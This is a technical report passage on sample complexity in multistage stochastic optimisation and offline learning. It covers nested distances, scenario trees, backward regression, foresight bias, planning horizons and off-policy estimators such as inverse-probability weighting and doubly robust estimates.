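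*Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* (Pflug and Pichler, 2026) explains that when a decision is made before anything is observed, replacing the true distribution with another changes the lowest achievable expected loss by at most the Wasserstein distance between them times a constant. The constant measures how sharply the loss can change with the random events. If later decisions can respond to observations, a small Wasserstein distance is not enough, and the conditional distributions must match as well.

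An example adapted from *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) shows why. Suppose product A always has early orders of 0.5, and its later orders are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Product B has the same distribution of later orders, but its early orders are 0.499 when the later orders will be 0 and 0.501 when they will be 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two products' order distributions is only 0.001. Yet the producer of A does best by making 1 unit, with an expected squared gap of 0.25, while the producer of B can tell the later orders from the early ones and has no loss.

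The nested distance, also called the adapted Wasserstein distance, takes this difference into account. Let P and Q be the distributions of two processes with two stages. Pair up their first observations, x from P and y from Q, and write P_x and Q_y for the distributions of the second observation given the first. The nested distance is

min E[ |x − y| + W(P_x, Q_y) ],

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the first observations. For A and B, the first observations are 0.001 apart. Given the first observation, later orders are certain for B but could be either 0 or 1 for A, which adds 0.5. The nested distance is therefore 0.501. With more stages, the same comparison continues along every branch.

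Pflug and Pichler prove in *A Distance for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Models* that the nested distance bounds the difference in optimal values between multi-stage problems, as the Wasserstein distance does for problems with a single decision. If two problems differ only in the distribution of the random events, and the loss is suitably regular, their optimal values differ by at most a constant times the nested distance. In the guessing problem, the constant is 1 and the optimal values are 1/4 and 0, so the nested distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least 1/4 at every sample size.

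*Fundamental Properties of Process Distances* (2017) compares the recorded paths to a fan because they all separate at the first observation and never branch again. The rest of a path is therefore known after its first observation, whereas in the true process several continuations remain possible after each observation.

The failure also affects decisions about when to stop. In another example from Backhoff and colleagues, a random walk starts at 0 and takes two standard normal steps. The aim is to stop it at the lowest expected level, either at the start, after the first step or after the second. Because each step averages zero, every adapted stopping rule has an expected stopping level of zero. On recorded walks, however, the first step identifies the walk, so a rule can stop there if the second step went up and continue if it went down. As the sample grows, the average stopping level under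 this rule tends to −1/√(2π), or about −0.40.

### Rounding the records

Backhoff and colleagues solve this problem by rounding. They divide the range of possible observations into equal cells and replace each recorded value with the centre of its cell. Paths that pass through the same cell merge, and can then branch again. The rounded paths, each with probability 1/n, form what they call the adapted empirical measure. When n is large, an optimiser can safely consider any rule on these records, because rounding has removed the exact values that identified individual paths.

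If each stage has one quantity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the cells are n^(−1/(T+1)) wide. With two stages and 1,000 records, the width is n^(−1/3), or 0.1. The cells are much like the producer's bins, whose best number also grew as the cube root of n, and the same trade-off applies.

Backhoff and colleagues prove that the nested distance between the adapted empirical measure and the true distribution tends to zero with probability one, for any distribution on a bounded range. If the conditional distributions also change smoothly with past observations, the average distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(T+1)) for one quantity per stage, and as n^(−1/(dT)) for d quantities when d is 3 or more. The latter is also the rate at which the ordinary empirical distribution converges in Wasserstein distance. If the future depends only on the latest observation, a modified version of the measure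 groups records by that observation alone, and its rate doesn't depend on the number of stages.

The rate is very slow when there are many quantities. For two stages and 100 stocks, it is n^(−1/200), which is still 0.94 for 100,000 records, and each cell would be nearly as wide as the whole range. Reppen and Soner's networks learned much more than this from the same number of records, but they were solving only one problem, whose best rule was a constant, whereas closeness in nested distance guarantees good results for a whole family of problems.

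Smoothing is an alternative to rounding. Pflug and Pichler blur each recorded path slightly, so that paths with similar pasts can no longer be told apart. They prove that the result converges in nested distance if the blur shrinks at a suitable rate and the true distribution is regular enough. *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) proves that the error of such an estimator shrinks at a rate of nearly n^(−1/2) when the true density is very smooth.

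These results mostly assume independent paths, whereas a company may have only one long history. Mirmominov and Wiesel (2025), in *Convergence of the adapted empirical measure for mixing observations*, consider a single series cut into consecutive blocks, such as days of hourly trading volumes or weeks of hourly temperatures. They show that rounding still works, at the same rates as for independent paths, if the influence of one block on later ones fades quickly enough. This makes the method more useful in practice, but it does not help when the data cover only one block, as with ten years of data for a ten-year problem.

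### What the theorems do not prove

Theorem 7.1 implies that in-sample loss can be badly misleading. Every adapted rule has an expected loss of at least v*, so if the in-sample loss has fallen to v_ant, it understates the rule's expected loss by at least v* − v_ant, which is 0.25 in the production problem. But the theorem does not imply that the learned rule will do badly on new records.

Suppose the producer has 100 records and uses a rule that sets production equal to the recorded demand at each recorded level of early orders. Production moves smoothly but very quickly away from that amount on either side, and the producer can choose any rule for the levels in between. The table gives approximate figures for three choices.

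| Production away from the records | In-sample loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The best amount, 1 + 2Z₁ | 0 | 0.25 |
| The demand for the nearest past product | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always 10 | 0 | 65 |

All three rules have completely overlearned the data. One of them is almost as good as the best adapted rule, because new products rarely fall within the narrow spikes around the records. The theorem doesn't favour any of the three. The kind of rule a learner finds depends on the class of rules and the training method, and some methods find fairly harmless ones.

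Baros and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that Reppen and Soner showed "unavoidably poor generalisation" in very large models. Reppen and Soner write only that such rules "do not always generalize", and add that they do not claim overlearning is impossible to alleviate. The narrower conclusion that Baros and colleagues draw, that in-sample loss is a poor guide to out-of-sample loss, does follow.

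The evidence for poor out-of-sample results comes from experiments on a single problem, which combines many useless observations with unlimited bets and a utility function that severely penalizes large losses. In the production problem, by comparison, copying the nearest past product only doubles the expected loss.

*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Small networks were trained on 256,000 simulated paths and tested on 2.56 million fresh ones, with 100 training runs for each setting. Both in-sample and out-of-sample, larger networks came closer to the best value, and more training paths made the results less variable. This does not contradict Theorem 7.1, since networks that small could hardly have memorised 256,000 paths.

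## What more decision stages do to the error

The investor in the overlearning experiments made only one real decision. A shop that orders every week for a year makes 52, and each order affects how much stock it has when it places the next. Some published estimates of how much data such problems require grow by a large factor with every additional stage, while others, such as the bounds for simple stocking rules, hardly depend on the number of stages.

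### Scenario trees

A scenario tree is a finite model of the future that branches at every stage. The planner draws N possible values of the next observation. For each of these, they draw N values of the observation after that, conditional on the earlier one, and so on until the last stage. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario. The planner then works out the best action at every branching point, as if the tree contained everything that could happen.

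If the planner already knows the first observation, a problem with T stages and N branches at each branching point has N^(T−1) scenarios. The average over the N branches at each point estimates a conditional expectation, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. An error of ε therefore requires about 1/ε² branches at each point and about (1/ε²)^(T−1) scenarios in total. *Computational complexity of stochastic programs* (Shapiro, 2019) gives this rate for finding a first decision whose expected loss is within ε of the optimum.

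| Stages | Scenarios for an error of 0.1 | Scenarios for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 100 million | 25.6 billion |

These figures leave out constant factors and assume that costs have a standard deviation of about 1. *A note on sample complexity of multistage stochastic programs* derives a lower bound for this method that is comparable to the upper bounds, so the growth is not just a result of loose analysis. Şen, Hu and Kuhn (2026), in *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization*, add that no method of this type can do much better, even if the stages are independent.

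But if the stages are independent, the planner needs far fewer observations than scenarios, because every branching point at a given stage can share the same N next values. With five stages and N = 100, the planner needs only 400 draws, which combine into 100 million scenarios. Each further stage adds about 100 draws, or somewhat more to keep the total error the same. The main difficulty is computing the best actions.

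Shapiro's example is planning Brazil's hydroelectric reservoirs over 120 monthly stages. Even two branches per stage would give more than 10³⁵ scenarios. The planners use stochastic dual dynamic programming, which approximates future cost as a function of the current state instead of listing scenarios. Across 20 separately sampled versions of the problem, the average cost of the resulting policy had a standard deviation of only about 4%, so sampling error was modest despite the long horizon.

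Computing the policy was harder. When the model allowed river inflows to depend on earlier inflows, the number of state variables rose from four to eight, and the gap between the policy's cost and the computed lower bound rose from 4% to 20%. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) describes this as typical of such methods, which can handle many stages but relatively few state variables.

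If the stages can depend on one another in any way, each history needs its own set of continuations. A simulator can generate them, but recorded paths rarely share a history and then diverge. The scenario-tree results therefore apply to a planner with better information than most companies have.

A planner with a simulator can sometimes avoid the exponential growth. Şen and colleagues study nested conditional expectations, such as the value of an option that the holder can exercise on several dates. They use many small trees and a few large ones, which serve only to correct the small trees' error. A small tree and the larger tree that extends it share samples, so the difference between them varies little. The number of scenarios is then of order 1/ε², times a power of log(1/ε) that rises with T if the costs have kinks. For five nested expectations and an error of 0.1, this is about 79,000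 scenarios, compared with 10 billion for a single tree, again leaving out constants.

Another approach is to use small trees and test the decision rules they produce. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2011), in *Scenario Trees and Policy Selection for Multistage Stochastic Programming using Machine Learning*, generated many small trees with random branching for a problem with 50 stages. Most points in such a tree have only one successor. They solved each tree, fitted a regression from histories to the tree's decisions, and tested the resulting rule on fresh scenarios. Only a small fraction of the rules did very well, but the tests found them. Defourny and colleagues warn that a tree's optimal value is a poor guide to the quality of its decisions.

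### Learning backwards by regression

Regression pools similar histories, so it does not need several continuations of the same history. For the contract that the holder can cash in once, each stage of the dynamic programming recursion compares the payoff from cashing in with the conditional expectation of the contract's value at the next stage.

The learner starts at the last stage, where the value is the payoff. For the stage before, they use all the recorded paths to regress the last payoff on what the holder knew at that earlier stage. The fitted function estimates the value of waiting. The learner compares this estimate with the payoff from cashing in, records the better choice on each path, and moves back another stage.

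There are two common ways to form the next target. The method of Longstaff and Schwartz uses the regression only to decide whether the holder would wait, then uses the payoff from that decision on the recorded path as the target. The method of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy puts the estimated value into the target.

The difference matters when a regression is wrong. The contract pays 10.5 today, 8 or 12 tomorrow, or 7 or 13 the day after. Suppose the regression estimates the average payoff on the last day as 8.8 instead of 10. The holder still rightly turns down 8 tomorrow and accepts 12, so with recorded payoffs as the target, a large sample gives the correct value of waiting today, 11. With the estimate as the target, the value is (12 + 8.8)/2 = 10.4, so the holder takes 10.5 today and loses 0.5 on average. However, recorded payoffs of 7 and 13 are noisier than a single estimate, so using them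 as the target produces more variance.

Fitted Q-iteration applies the same idea to problems in which actions affect later states, such as ordering stock. It fits Q(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The regression target is the recorded cost plus the lowest fitted Q in the next state. Each round of regression extends the calculation by one stage.

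Park and Hanasusanto (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Data-driven Multistage Stochastic Programming under Markovian Uncertainty*, prove that backward regression can avoid exponential growth in T. They assume that the random events are exogenous and that their future depends only on the latest observation, in the same way at every stage. Their method estimates each conditional expectation from past moments with similar observations, giving no weight to moments outside a fixed radius. It learns from two independent historical series, each with about

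T^(p+3) / ε^(p+2)

observations, where p is the number of random quantities at each stage.

Most of this formula follows from keeping the error at each stage to about ε/T, so that the errors add up to at most ε. The radius must then be proportional to ε/T. With p quantities, it takes about (T/ε)^p observations to find one within the radius, and about (T/ε)² times as many to average out the noise. Multiplying these gives (T/ε)^(p+2), and the formula has one more factor of T.

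Park and Hanasusanto give the scenario-tree requirement as T^T/ε^(2T), which is larger than Shapiro's. The table compares the two formulas for an error of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Stages | Scenario tree | Backward regression, 1 quantity | Backward regression, 10 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 3 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10⁵ | 10²¹ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10⁷ | 10²⁵ |

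Regression's requirement grows exponentially with the number of quantities instead of the number of stages. With one quantity, regression is far better on long horizons. With ten, its requirement is larger than the alternative's up to about eight stages, and impractically large however many stages there are. The proof also assumes that every possible observation can follow every other, with at least some minimum probability density. Demand or prices that change only a little from day to day would not meet this condition.

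### Foresight bias

Backward regression often uses the same paths to fit a rule and to estimate its value. Suppose a holder can take 10 tomorrow or wait for a final payoff of 7 or 13, with equal probability. Waiting is also worth 10 on average, so every rule has the same value. The learner has 100 paths and sorts them into bins of equal size by tomorrow's temperature, which has nothing to do with the payoff. The fitted rule is to wait in each bin where the average final payoff exceeds 10.

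| Bins | Value on the same paths | Value on fresh paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.12 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.37 | 10 |
| 100 | 11.50 | 10 |

The excess in the middle column is foresight bias. The learner waits on the paths, or in the bins, where waiting happened to pay off, and then counts those same payoffs as the value of the rule. With one path per bin, the rule completely overfits the data, and the value of 11.5 is what a holder who knew the final payoff would earn.

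With more stages, foresight bias can also make decisions worse. If the learner uses the ten-bin values as the target for today's decision, waiting appears to be worth 10.37 on average. A holder offered 10.2 today would then turn it down and lose 0.2.

Valuing the final rule on fresh paths removes the upward bias from the reported value but does not correct the targets the learner used. Park and Hanasusanto's method alternates between its two series from stage to stage, so it never uses the same series to estimate the values at two consecutive stages. This should reduce foresight bias, although the method uses each series again two stages earlier.

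### How errors build up

The limit on accumulated error grows in proportion to the number of decisions remaining. Let e be the largest error that any regression makes in estimating its own target. At the last decision, the estimated cost of each action is wrong by at most e. One stage earlier, the target already contains that error, so the estimate may be wrong by up to 2e. The error k decisions from the end, counting the last as k = 1, is at most k·e. Choosing the lowest estimated cost does not magnify the error, because the lowest cost cannot change by more than the largest change in any of the costs.

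A learner who picks the action with the lowest estimated cost may underestimate that action's cost and overestimate the best one's. The loss from one decision is therefore at most twice the error at that stage. Adding up over T decisions gives

regret ≤ 2(e + 2e + … + T·e) = T(T + 1)·e.

The bound is 110e for ten decisions and 2,550e for fifty. If e falls as 1/√n, fifty decisions need about 540 times as many records as ten to keep the same bound.

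The actual regret is usually much lower because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error that affects all actions equally does not change the choice. However, e is the largest error in any situation, whereas regression keeps errors small only on average over the records. If the learned rule leads to some situations 20 times as often as they occur in the records, errors there can count 20 times as much as they do in that average.

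Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this accumulation in an artificial task that resembles a combination lock. The task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a fixed order. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the learner forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the end. The data covered the task uniformly, so the learner had examples of every action.

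One experiment compared two versions of a neural-network method related to fitted Q-iteration. The standard version uses one recorded cost plus the estimated value of the next state. The other adds up 64 recorded costs before using an estimated value, so information from the end of a 4,096-state task passes through about 64 estimates instead of 4,096. Low regression error at each stage did not guarantee accurate values. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the standard version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster as the task got longer.

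Park and colleagues also tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from stored records without further trials, on four difficult simulated robot tasks. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, which is about a million separate paths in the tasks with a robot arm. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, moving eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the data ran out. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

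Park and colleagues call the errors in the targets biases, but this report uses the word differently. Variance is an unlikely explanation for the failures, since a thousand times more data did not fix them. A narrow class is also unlikely to be the main cause, since larger networks did not fix them either. The failures may be mostly optimisation error, with training unable to find accurate values when each target depends on a long chain of earlier estimates.

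Adding up several recorded costs before using an estimate substantially improved results on many of the tasks without changing the networks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, also divides the policy into one part that picks an intermediate goal and another that determines how to reach it. Counting a variant of it, SHARSA was the only method with some success on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

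Using longer stretches of the record introduces a new source of bias. Suppose a shop orders sensibly this week and then orders far too much for the next three weeks. A target that adds up four weeks of recorded costs will count the cost of the surplus against this week's order, and more records of the same behaviour will not correct this. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short stretches of the record.

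*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner that optimises over segments of fixed length may be unable to distinguish an optimal policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data and in simple problems without randomness. For example, if servicing a machine costs money this week and prevents a breakdown in ten weeks, no four-week segment contains both the cost and the benefit. The robot results are consistent with this, because whether a segment is long enough depends on the task.

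### Planning less far ahead

A learner can also deliberately ignore distant consequences. In many problems, a reward k stages ahead counts for γ^k times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 stages for γ = 0.99. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a learner with little data may do better to plan with a lower γ, even when the resulting policy is evaluated with the true γ.

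They explain this by treating the planning horizon as a measure of capacity. Suppose the learner knows the reward for each action in each state but has to estimate where each action leads. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible set of transition probabilities, and every policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for a large enough γ at least 256 of them could be optimal, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of policies that the learner could select because of chance patterns in the data.

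Let H be the true effective horizon, h the one used for planning and R the highest reward per stage. Suppose the learner has n samples of each of the k combinations of state and action, and let M be the number of policies that could be optimal with horizon h. Rewritten in these terms, Jiang and colleagues' bound is

loss ≤ (H − h)·R + 2h²R·√( ln(2kM/d) / (2n) ),

with probability at least 1 − d. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future. The second covers errors in the estimated model, and it increases with h but shrinks as the data grow.

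For ten states, two actions, H = 100, d = 0.05 and M at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is lowest when h is about √n/10.4. Planning ten stages ahead would therefore require about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. The bound is far too pessimistic to use as practical advice, but the best planning horizon does increase with the amount of data, as the bound implies.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size with a true γ of 0.99. They gave the learner between 5 and 50 recorded paths of ten steps each, with randomly chosen actions. The best planning γ rose with the number of paths but averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three stages instead of 100. In a related experiment, lengthening the horizon always made policies look better in the estimated model, but their loss in the true problem first fell and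 then rose.

These problems probably favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the effect of a decision fades within a few steps. In the combination lock, a learner that looked only three stages ahead would have no reason to prefer the correct action until it was near the end.

The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but computing time was short. Jiang and colleagues used a planning program that simulates possible futures before each action. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures, an intermediate depth was always best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

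To choose γ in practice, they split the records into three parts, computed a policy from two, and evaluated it with a model estimated from the third. The results were close to those from the best fixed γ at each sample size. However, the evaluation is slightly biased because a policy's long-run value is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities.

For example, suppose a catalogue company earns $1 from a customer this month, keeps the customer each month with probability 0.8, and has a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The customer is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or $3.57. If the company is equally likely to estimate the probability as 0.7 or 0.9, its estimate is right on average, but the customer value it calculates averages $3.98. If the estimates are instead 0.75 and 0.85, the average is $3.67. Halving the error in the probability cuts the squared bias by a factor of about 19 but the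 variance by a factor of only about 5. Jiang and colleagues cite a general result by Mannor, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis that the bias shrinks much faster than the variance when samples are large enough. For long-run values, then, variance is usually the larger concern once there is a reasonable amount of data.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The exponential and nearly constant estimates answer different questions.

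| Result | Rules allowed | Dependence between stages | Loss | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario trees (Shapiro) | Any adapted rule | Any | Total cost, compared with the best adapted rule | Exponential, in scenarios |
| Backward regression (Park and Hanasusanto) | Any adapted rule | Latest observation only | Total cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, compared with the best adapted rule | A power of T, in observations |
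| Stocking rules (Xie, Ma and Xin) | One of three narrow classes | Any | Average weekly cost, compared with the best rule in the class | None or logarithmic, in paths |

The class of rules makes the largest difference. Suppose weekly demand is either high or low. There are 512 possible histories by the tenth order and more than 500 million by the thirtieth. If demand can depend on the past in any way, the best adapted rule may need a different order after each history, and no realistic record contains all of them. A base-stock rule with one level ignores nearly all of the history, so it has only one number to estimate, however long the horizon.

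Ignoring useful information still costs the shop money, but this loss is approximation error, which the bounds for stocking rules don't include. If high demand in one week reliably predicted low demand two weeks later, a shop with one base-stock level could have almost no estimation error and still do much worse than the best adapted rule.

Restricting the dependence between stages has a similar effect without narrowing the class. If only the latest observation matters, the shop can pool all the histories that end with the same observation. If demand is either high or low, this leaves two cases to learn at each stage instead of hundreds of millions. If the assumption is false, it adds bias, as wrongly assuming independence does.

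The error also depends on whether costs are averaged or totaled. An error of 0.1 in average weekly cost is an error of 5 in total cost over 50 weeks. To keep the error in total cost at 0.1, the shop would have to reduce the error in the weekly average to 0.002, which takes 2,500 times as many paths if the error falls as 1/√n. For the same rule and data, a bound on the number of paths needed that does not depend on T for average costs can therefore grow with the square of T for total costs.

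## Records that show only the outcome of the action taken

A shop that knows past demand can calculate how any ordering rule would have performed, but a doctor's records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different drug. Likewise, a website finds out whether a customer clicks on the advertisement it shows, but not whether the customer would have clicked on another.

Researchers call the rule that chose the recorded actions the logging rule. Logged data add a second source of variance, because an estimate depends on which treatments the logging rule happened to give patients, as well as on which patients are in the sample and how they happened to fare. If a new rule prescribes a rarely used drug, the learner has to judge that rule from the few patients who took the drug, even if the file contains many patients.

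Most research on logged data uses rewards instead of losses. A rule's value is its expected reward, so the best rule has the highest value.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a company showed an offer to 90% of its young customers and 10% of its old ones, choosing at random within each group. It now wants to know the value of showing the offer to everyone. A plain average over the customers who saw it would mostly reflect the young. The company can correct for this by dividing each reward by the probability that the customer would see the offer, so that each old customer who saw it counts ten times.

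In general, let xᵢ be what the website knows about customer i, a(xᵢ) the action that the new rule would take, rᵢ the recorded reward and pᵢ the probability with which the logging rule took the recorded action. The inverse-probability estimate of the new rule's value is

(1/n) · Σ 1{recorded action = a(xᵢ)} · rᵢ / pᵢ,

where 1{…} is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. To see that it is right on average, fix a customer for whom the action a(x) has an expected reward of m. The logging rule takes this action with probability p, and the customer's term then averages m/p. Otherwise the term is zero. Its overall average is therefore p · m/p = m.

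The argument holds only if p is positive for every action the new rule might take and the logging rule chose actions using only recorded information and chance. If a doctor gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and the file doesn't mention frailty, the drug will look worse than it is. More records of the same kind would not correct this bias.

Even when both conditions hold, the variance can be very large. Suppose the logging rule took an action 1% of the time, and the reward of that action is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The new rule always takes that action, so its value is 0.5. Each record contributes 100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise, so the variance per record is 100² × 0.005 − 0.5² = 49.75. The root mean squared error of the estimate from n records, which reflects both bias and variance, is √(49.75/n), or 0.71 with 100 records and 0.07 with 10,000.

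With 100 records, the estimate equals the number of times the action appeared and succeeded. It is 0 in 61% of samples, 1 in 30%, and 2 or more in 9%, although no rule can have a value above 1.

A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 20, each success contributes 20 instead of 100. The variance falls by a factor of 25, but the estimate now averages 0.1, so it has a bias of −0.4. The root mean squared error is 0.42 with 100 records and 0.40 with 10,000. This cap makes the estimate more accurate than the uncapped one only when there are fewer than about 300 records. The best cap rises with the amount of data, from about 33 for 100 records to about 98 for 10,000.

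Even the best cap leaves an error of 0.41 with 100 records. Always answering zero would give an error of 0.5, so the small sample contains very little information about this action under any cap.

### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. The learner fits a model of the reward for each action and customer, then averages the model's predictions for the actions that the new rule would take. The variance is usually low because the model uses all the records and the estimate has no large weights. But the estimate is biased if the model is wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the learner fits the model without taking the new rule into account, so the model may be accurate for the actions that the logging rule usually took but poor for those the new rule would take.

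They combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimate. Let q(x) be the model's prediction for the action a(x). The estimate is

(1/n) · Σ [ q(xᵢ) + 1{recorded action = a(xᵢ)} · (rᵢ − q(xᵢ)) / pᵢ ].

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction for every customer and uses inverse-probability weighting only to correct the model's errors. The table adds two rows to the earlier example, for a model that predicts a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

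| Estimate | Error with 100 records | Error with 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Inverse-probability, weights capped at 20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Outcome model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Doubly robust, with the same model | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The improvement from the first row to the last follows from the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues. The original variance of 49.75 is the sum of 25 from the randomness of the reward and 24.75 from the randomness of the logging rule's choice. The doubly robust estimate leaves the first part unchanged but reduces the second to 3.96, because it makes that part proportional to the model's squared error, 0.2², instead of the squared expected reward, 0.5², as in the inverse-probability estimate. With 100 records, the biased model still does much better than either estimate.

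Doubly robust estimates are named for a second advantage, which matters when the learner has to estimate the logging probabilities. The bias of a doubly robust estimate is the average product of the errors in the model and in the probabilities, so it is zero if either is right. Suppose the learner estimates that the logging rule took the action 1.25% of the time instead of 1%, and the outcome model is 0.2 too low. On average, the inverse-probability estimate is then 0.1 too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 0.04 too low.

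Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimates on nine public classification data sets. For each record, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen answer was right, and used this to estimate a classifier's error rate. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than inverse-probability weighting on seven of the sets, equally accurate on one and very slightly worse on one. The outcome model had by far the largest bias, but it was more accurate than inverse-probability weighting on the two smallest sets, which had 214 and 336 records.

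The choice of estimate mattered more for learning a new classifier. On a set of handwritten digits, one learning method had an error rate of 64% with inverse-probability weighting and 9% with the doubly robust estimate. The likely reason is the optimizer's curse, which is stronger when the estimates are noisier.

### Penalising variance

The optimizer's curse favours rules that take rare actions, because the estimates for those rules are the noisiest. Suppose long experience has shown that the website's usual action is worth 0.6. The rare action is really worth 0.5, but the website has only 100 records to estimate its value from. A single recorded success raises the rare action's inverse-probability estimate to 1, so the website would switch to the worse action in 39% of samples.

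Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, therefore choose the rule that minimises

capped estimate of the loss + λ · √(s²/n),

where s² is the sample variance of the rule's weighted losses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty differs from one rule to another, unlike a penalty for the capacity of a whole class.

Their bound on the expected loss shows how variance and capacity interact. As *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarises it, leaving out constants, the expected loss is at most the capped estimate plus

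√(s² · C / n) + C/n,

where C measures the capacity of the class. In the first term the variance multiplies the capacity. If a learner moves to a class with four times the capacity and to rules with four times the variance, it needs 16 times as many records to keep that term the same.

The scale of the losses also matters, unlike in ordinary empirical risk minimisation. If all losses are positive, a rule that never agrees with a recorded action has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score, with no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by rescaling losses to between −1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, so that a rule that avoids all the recorded actions gets the worst score. On this scale, capping the weights can only raise a rule's estimated loss, so capping also discourages rules that take rare actions.

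They tested the penalty on four data sets in which each item can have several labels, such as the topics of a news article. A logging rule, trained on 5% of the data, assigned the labels, and the learner saw only how many were wrong. Over ten runs, adding the penalty to capped weighting reduced errors on all four sets, by 0.3% to 22% with one optimisation method and by 2% to 25% with another. But most of the extra errors due to incomplete records remained, since a learner that saw the correct labels made 37% to 76% fewer errors than the best penalised rule.

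### Regret when the logging probabilities are unknown

A website can store the probabilities with which it chose each action, but a hospital usually has to estimate them from patients' characteristics. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, study what this does to the estimation error for yes-or-no rules, such as whom to admit to a training programme. (They call it regret, but they compare the learned rule only with the best one in its class.)

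Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee of order √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension, relies on inverse-probability weighting with known probabilities. The guarantee generally weakens if the learner has to estimate the probabilities, because errors in them directly affect the estimated values. Athey and Wager prove that choosing the rule with the highest doubly robust estimate restores the √(V/n) rate under regularity conditions.

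This is because the bias is roughly the product of the errors in the outcome model and the estimated probabilities. Suppose there are n = 10,000 records and each typical error is 0.1. The bias is then around 0.01, which is no larger than 1/√n. Athey and Wager need the bias to be this small for all the rules in the class at once, since the learner might choose any of them.

Their result also means the learner doesn't have to predict each person's benefit accurately. If a programme must admit everyone below some age, for example, the learner needs only reliable averages for age groups. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how many records are enough.

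Opocher (2026) cautions in *Producing Policy Recommendations* that such guarantees usually describe a method's average performance over all the samples it might have received, not the recommendation from the sample at hand. Opocher adds that they also cover the worst possible distribution, which may be quite implausible in practice.

### Pessimism and coverage

A learner is pessimistic if it judges each action by a cautious estimate of its value instead of the most likely one. Suppose the estimate for every action is within a known margin u of the truth, with a larger margin for actions that are rare in the records. The pessimistic learner subtracts the margin from each estimate and picks the action with the highest result. Then

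value of chosen action ≥ its estimate − its margin ≥ best action's estimate − u_best ≥ value of best action − 2u_best,

where u_best is the margin for the best action. The regret is at most 2u_best, however inaccurate the other estimates are. A learner that simply picks the highest estimate has no such protection, because its regret can be as large as the sum of the margins for the best action and the chosen one.

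Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, prove a similar result for decisions such as drug doses and prices. Their penalty has one part for variance and one for possible bias. The bias part is larger when the recorded decisions and customers are further from the ones in question. They don't need the logging probabilities, but they assume that the logging rule used only recorded information and that costs change gradually with the decision.

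Pessimism can lead a website to reject the best action when that action is rare in the records. The table returns to the website whose usual action is worth 0.6, now with 10,000 records, 1% of which show the rare action. It compares switching whenever the inverse-probability estimate is above 0.6 with switching only when the estimate minus one standard error is above 0.6.

| True value of the rare action | Switches without a penalty | Switches after subtracting one standard error |
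|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% of samples | Less than 1% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 56% |

Pessimism cuts the average regret from about 0.007 to less than 0.001 when the rare action is worse, but raises it from about 0.013 to 0.044 when the rare action is better. This trade-off may well be acceptable in medicine, where a bad new treatment can do serious harm, but it makes less sense for a website choosing between two headlines.

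How much pessimism harms the learned rule depends on coverage, meaning how often the logging rule took the actions that a good rule would take. Swaminathan and Joachims varied coverage by making their logging rule less and less random. Their method kept producing improvements as long as some randomness remained. When almost none was left, the learned rule only matched a version of the logging rule that always takes its most likely action. They note that if the logging rule never tries some actions, it is easy to construct cases in which no amount of data leads to the best rule.

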